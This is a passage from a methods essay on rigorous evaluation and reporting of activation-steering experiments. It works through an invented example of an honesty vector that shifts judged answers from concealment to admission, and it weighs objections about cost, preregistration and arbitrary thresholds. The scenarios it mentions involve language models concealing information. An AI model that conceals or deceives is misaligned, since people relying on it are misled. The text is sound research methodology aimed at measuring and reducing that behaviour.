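- the random seeds, the sampling settings and the number of answers per prompt;
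- the judge's version and instructions, and its agreement with people for steered and unsteered answers separately;
- an interval for every main result, calculated in a way that allows for repeated answers to the same prompt;
- the share of items that moved the wrong way;
- every output that the researchers excluded, with the reason and the condition it came from;
- the control directions, how the researchers matched them, and how similar they were to the real vector;
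- the tests that failed.

In the invented example, the judge's labels changed from concealment to admission on 270 scenarios and from admission to concealment on 60. The second number belongs in the report, although some of those 60 answers would probably have changed back with another random sample.

If a test finds no effect, the report should also show whether the test could have detected one. *SteerCheck* recommends checking this by adding directions whose similarity to the real vector is known, and reporting how similar they must be for the test to detect them.

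### Three objections

These demands could stifle exploratory work if they applied to every study. The invented example takes about 3,400 human ratings, and *SteerCheck* collected 4,104. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), preregistration can cause stress and lengthen projects, although researchers who have used it generally recommend it. But nobody needs to do all this to try out an idea. The work required should rise with the strength of the claim, and a paper that reports only a higher multiple-choice score needs no human ratings. Vaccaro points out that preregistration doesn't forbid unplanned discoveries. Researchers only have to label them as such, and can confirm them in a second experiment.

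Vaccaro rightly argues that low costs make it easier to keep searching until something works, in reply to some economists who have argued that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. But registration alone doesn't solve the problem, because a researcher can run the experiment first and register it afterwards. Test data that another group holds back until the setting is frozen would give better protection.

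Another objection, which is partly right, is that prompting and fine-tuning aren't tested this thoroughly. AxBench compared all three approaches but, as Yang and colleagues note, checked side effects only on instruction following and fluency. Yang and colleagues rightly put prompting through the same tests as steering in their own benchmark. In the invented example, the team tested the honesty prompt only for honesty, so it can't recommend the prompt over the vector until it has run the mathematics problems and jailbreaks on both.

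The third objection, that the thresholds are arbitrary, is partly correct. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* says that no universal accuracy threshold establishes validity. It recommends setting the standard before testing where possible, and justifying it by the claim, the severity of the errors, whether they can be reversed, and the alternatives. A loss of 7 points in mathematics matters more in a tutoring product than in one that drafts condolence letters. The invented vector would have passed the mathematics test with a limit of 10 points, and a team that chose its limit after seeing the result could have picked 10. Publishing the interval lets readers with other products apply their own limits.
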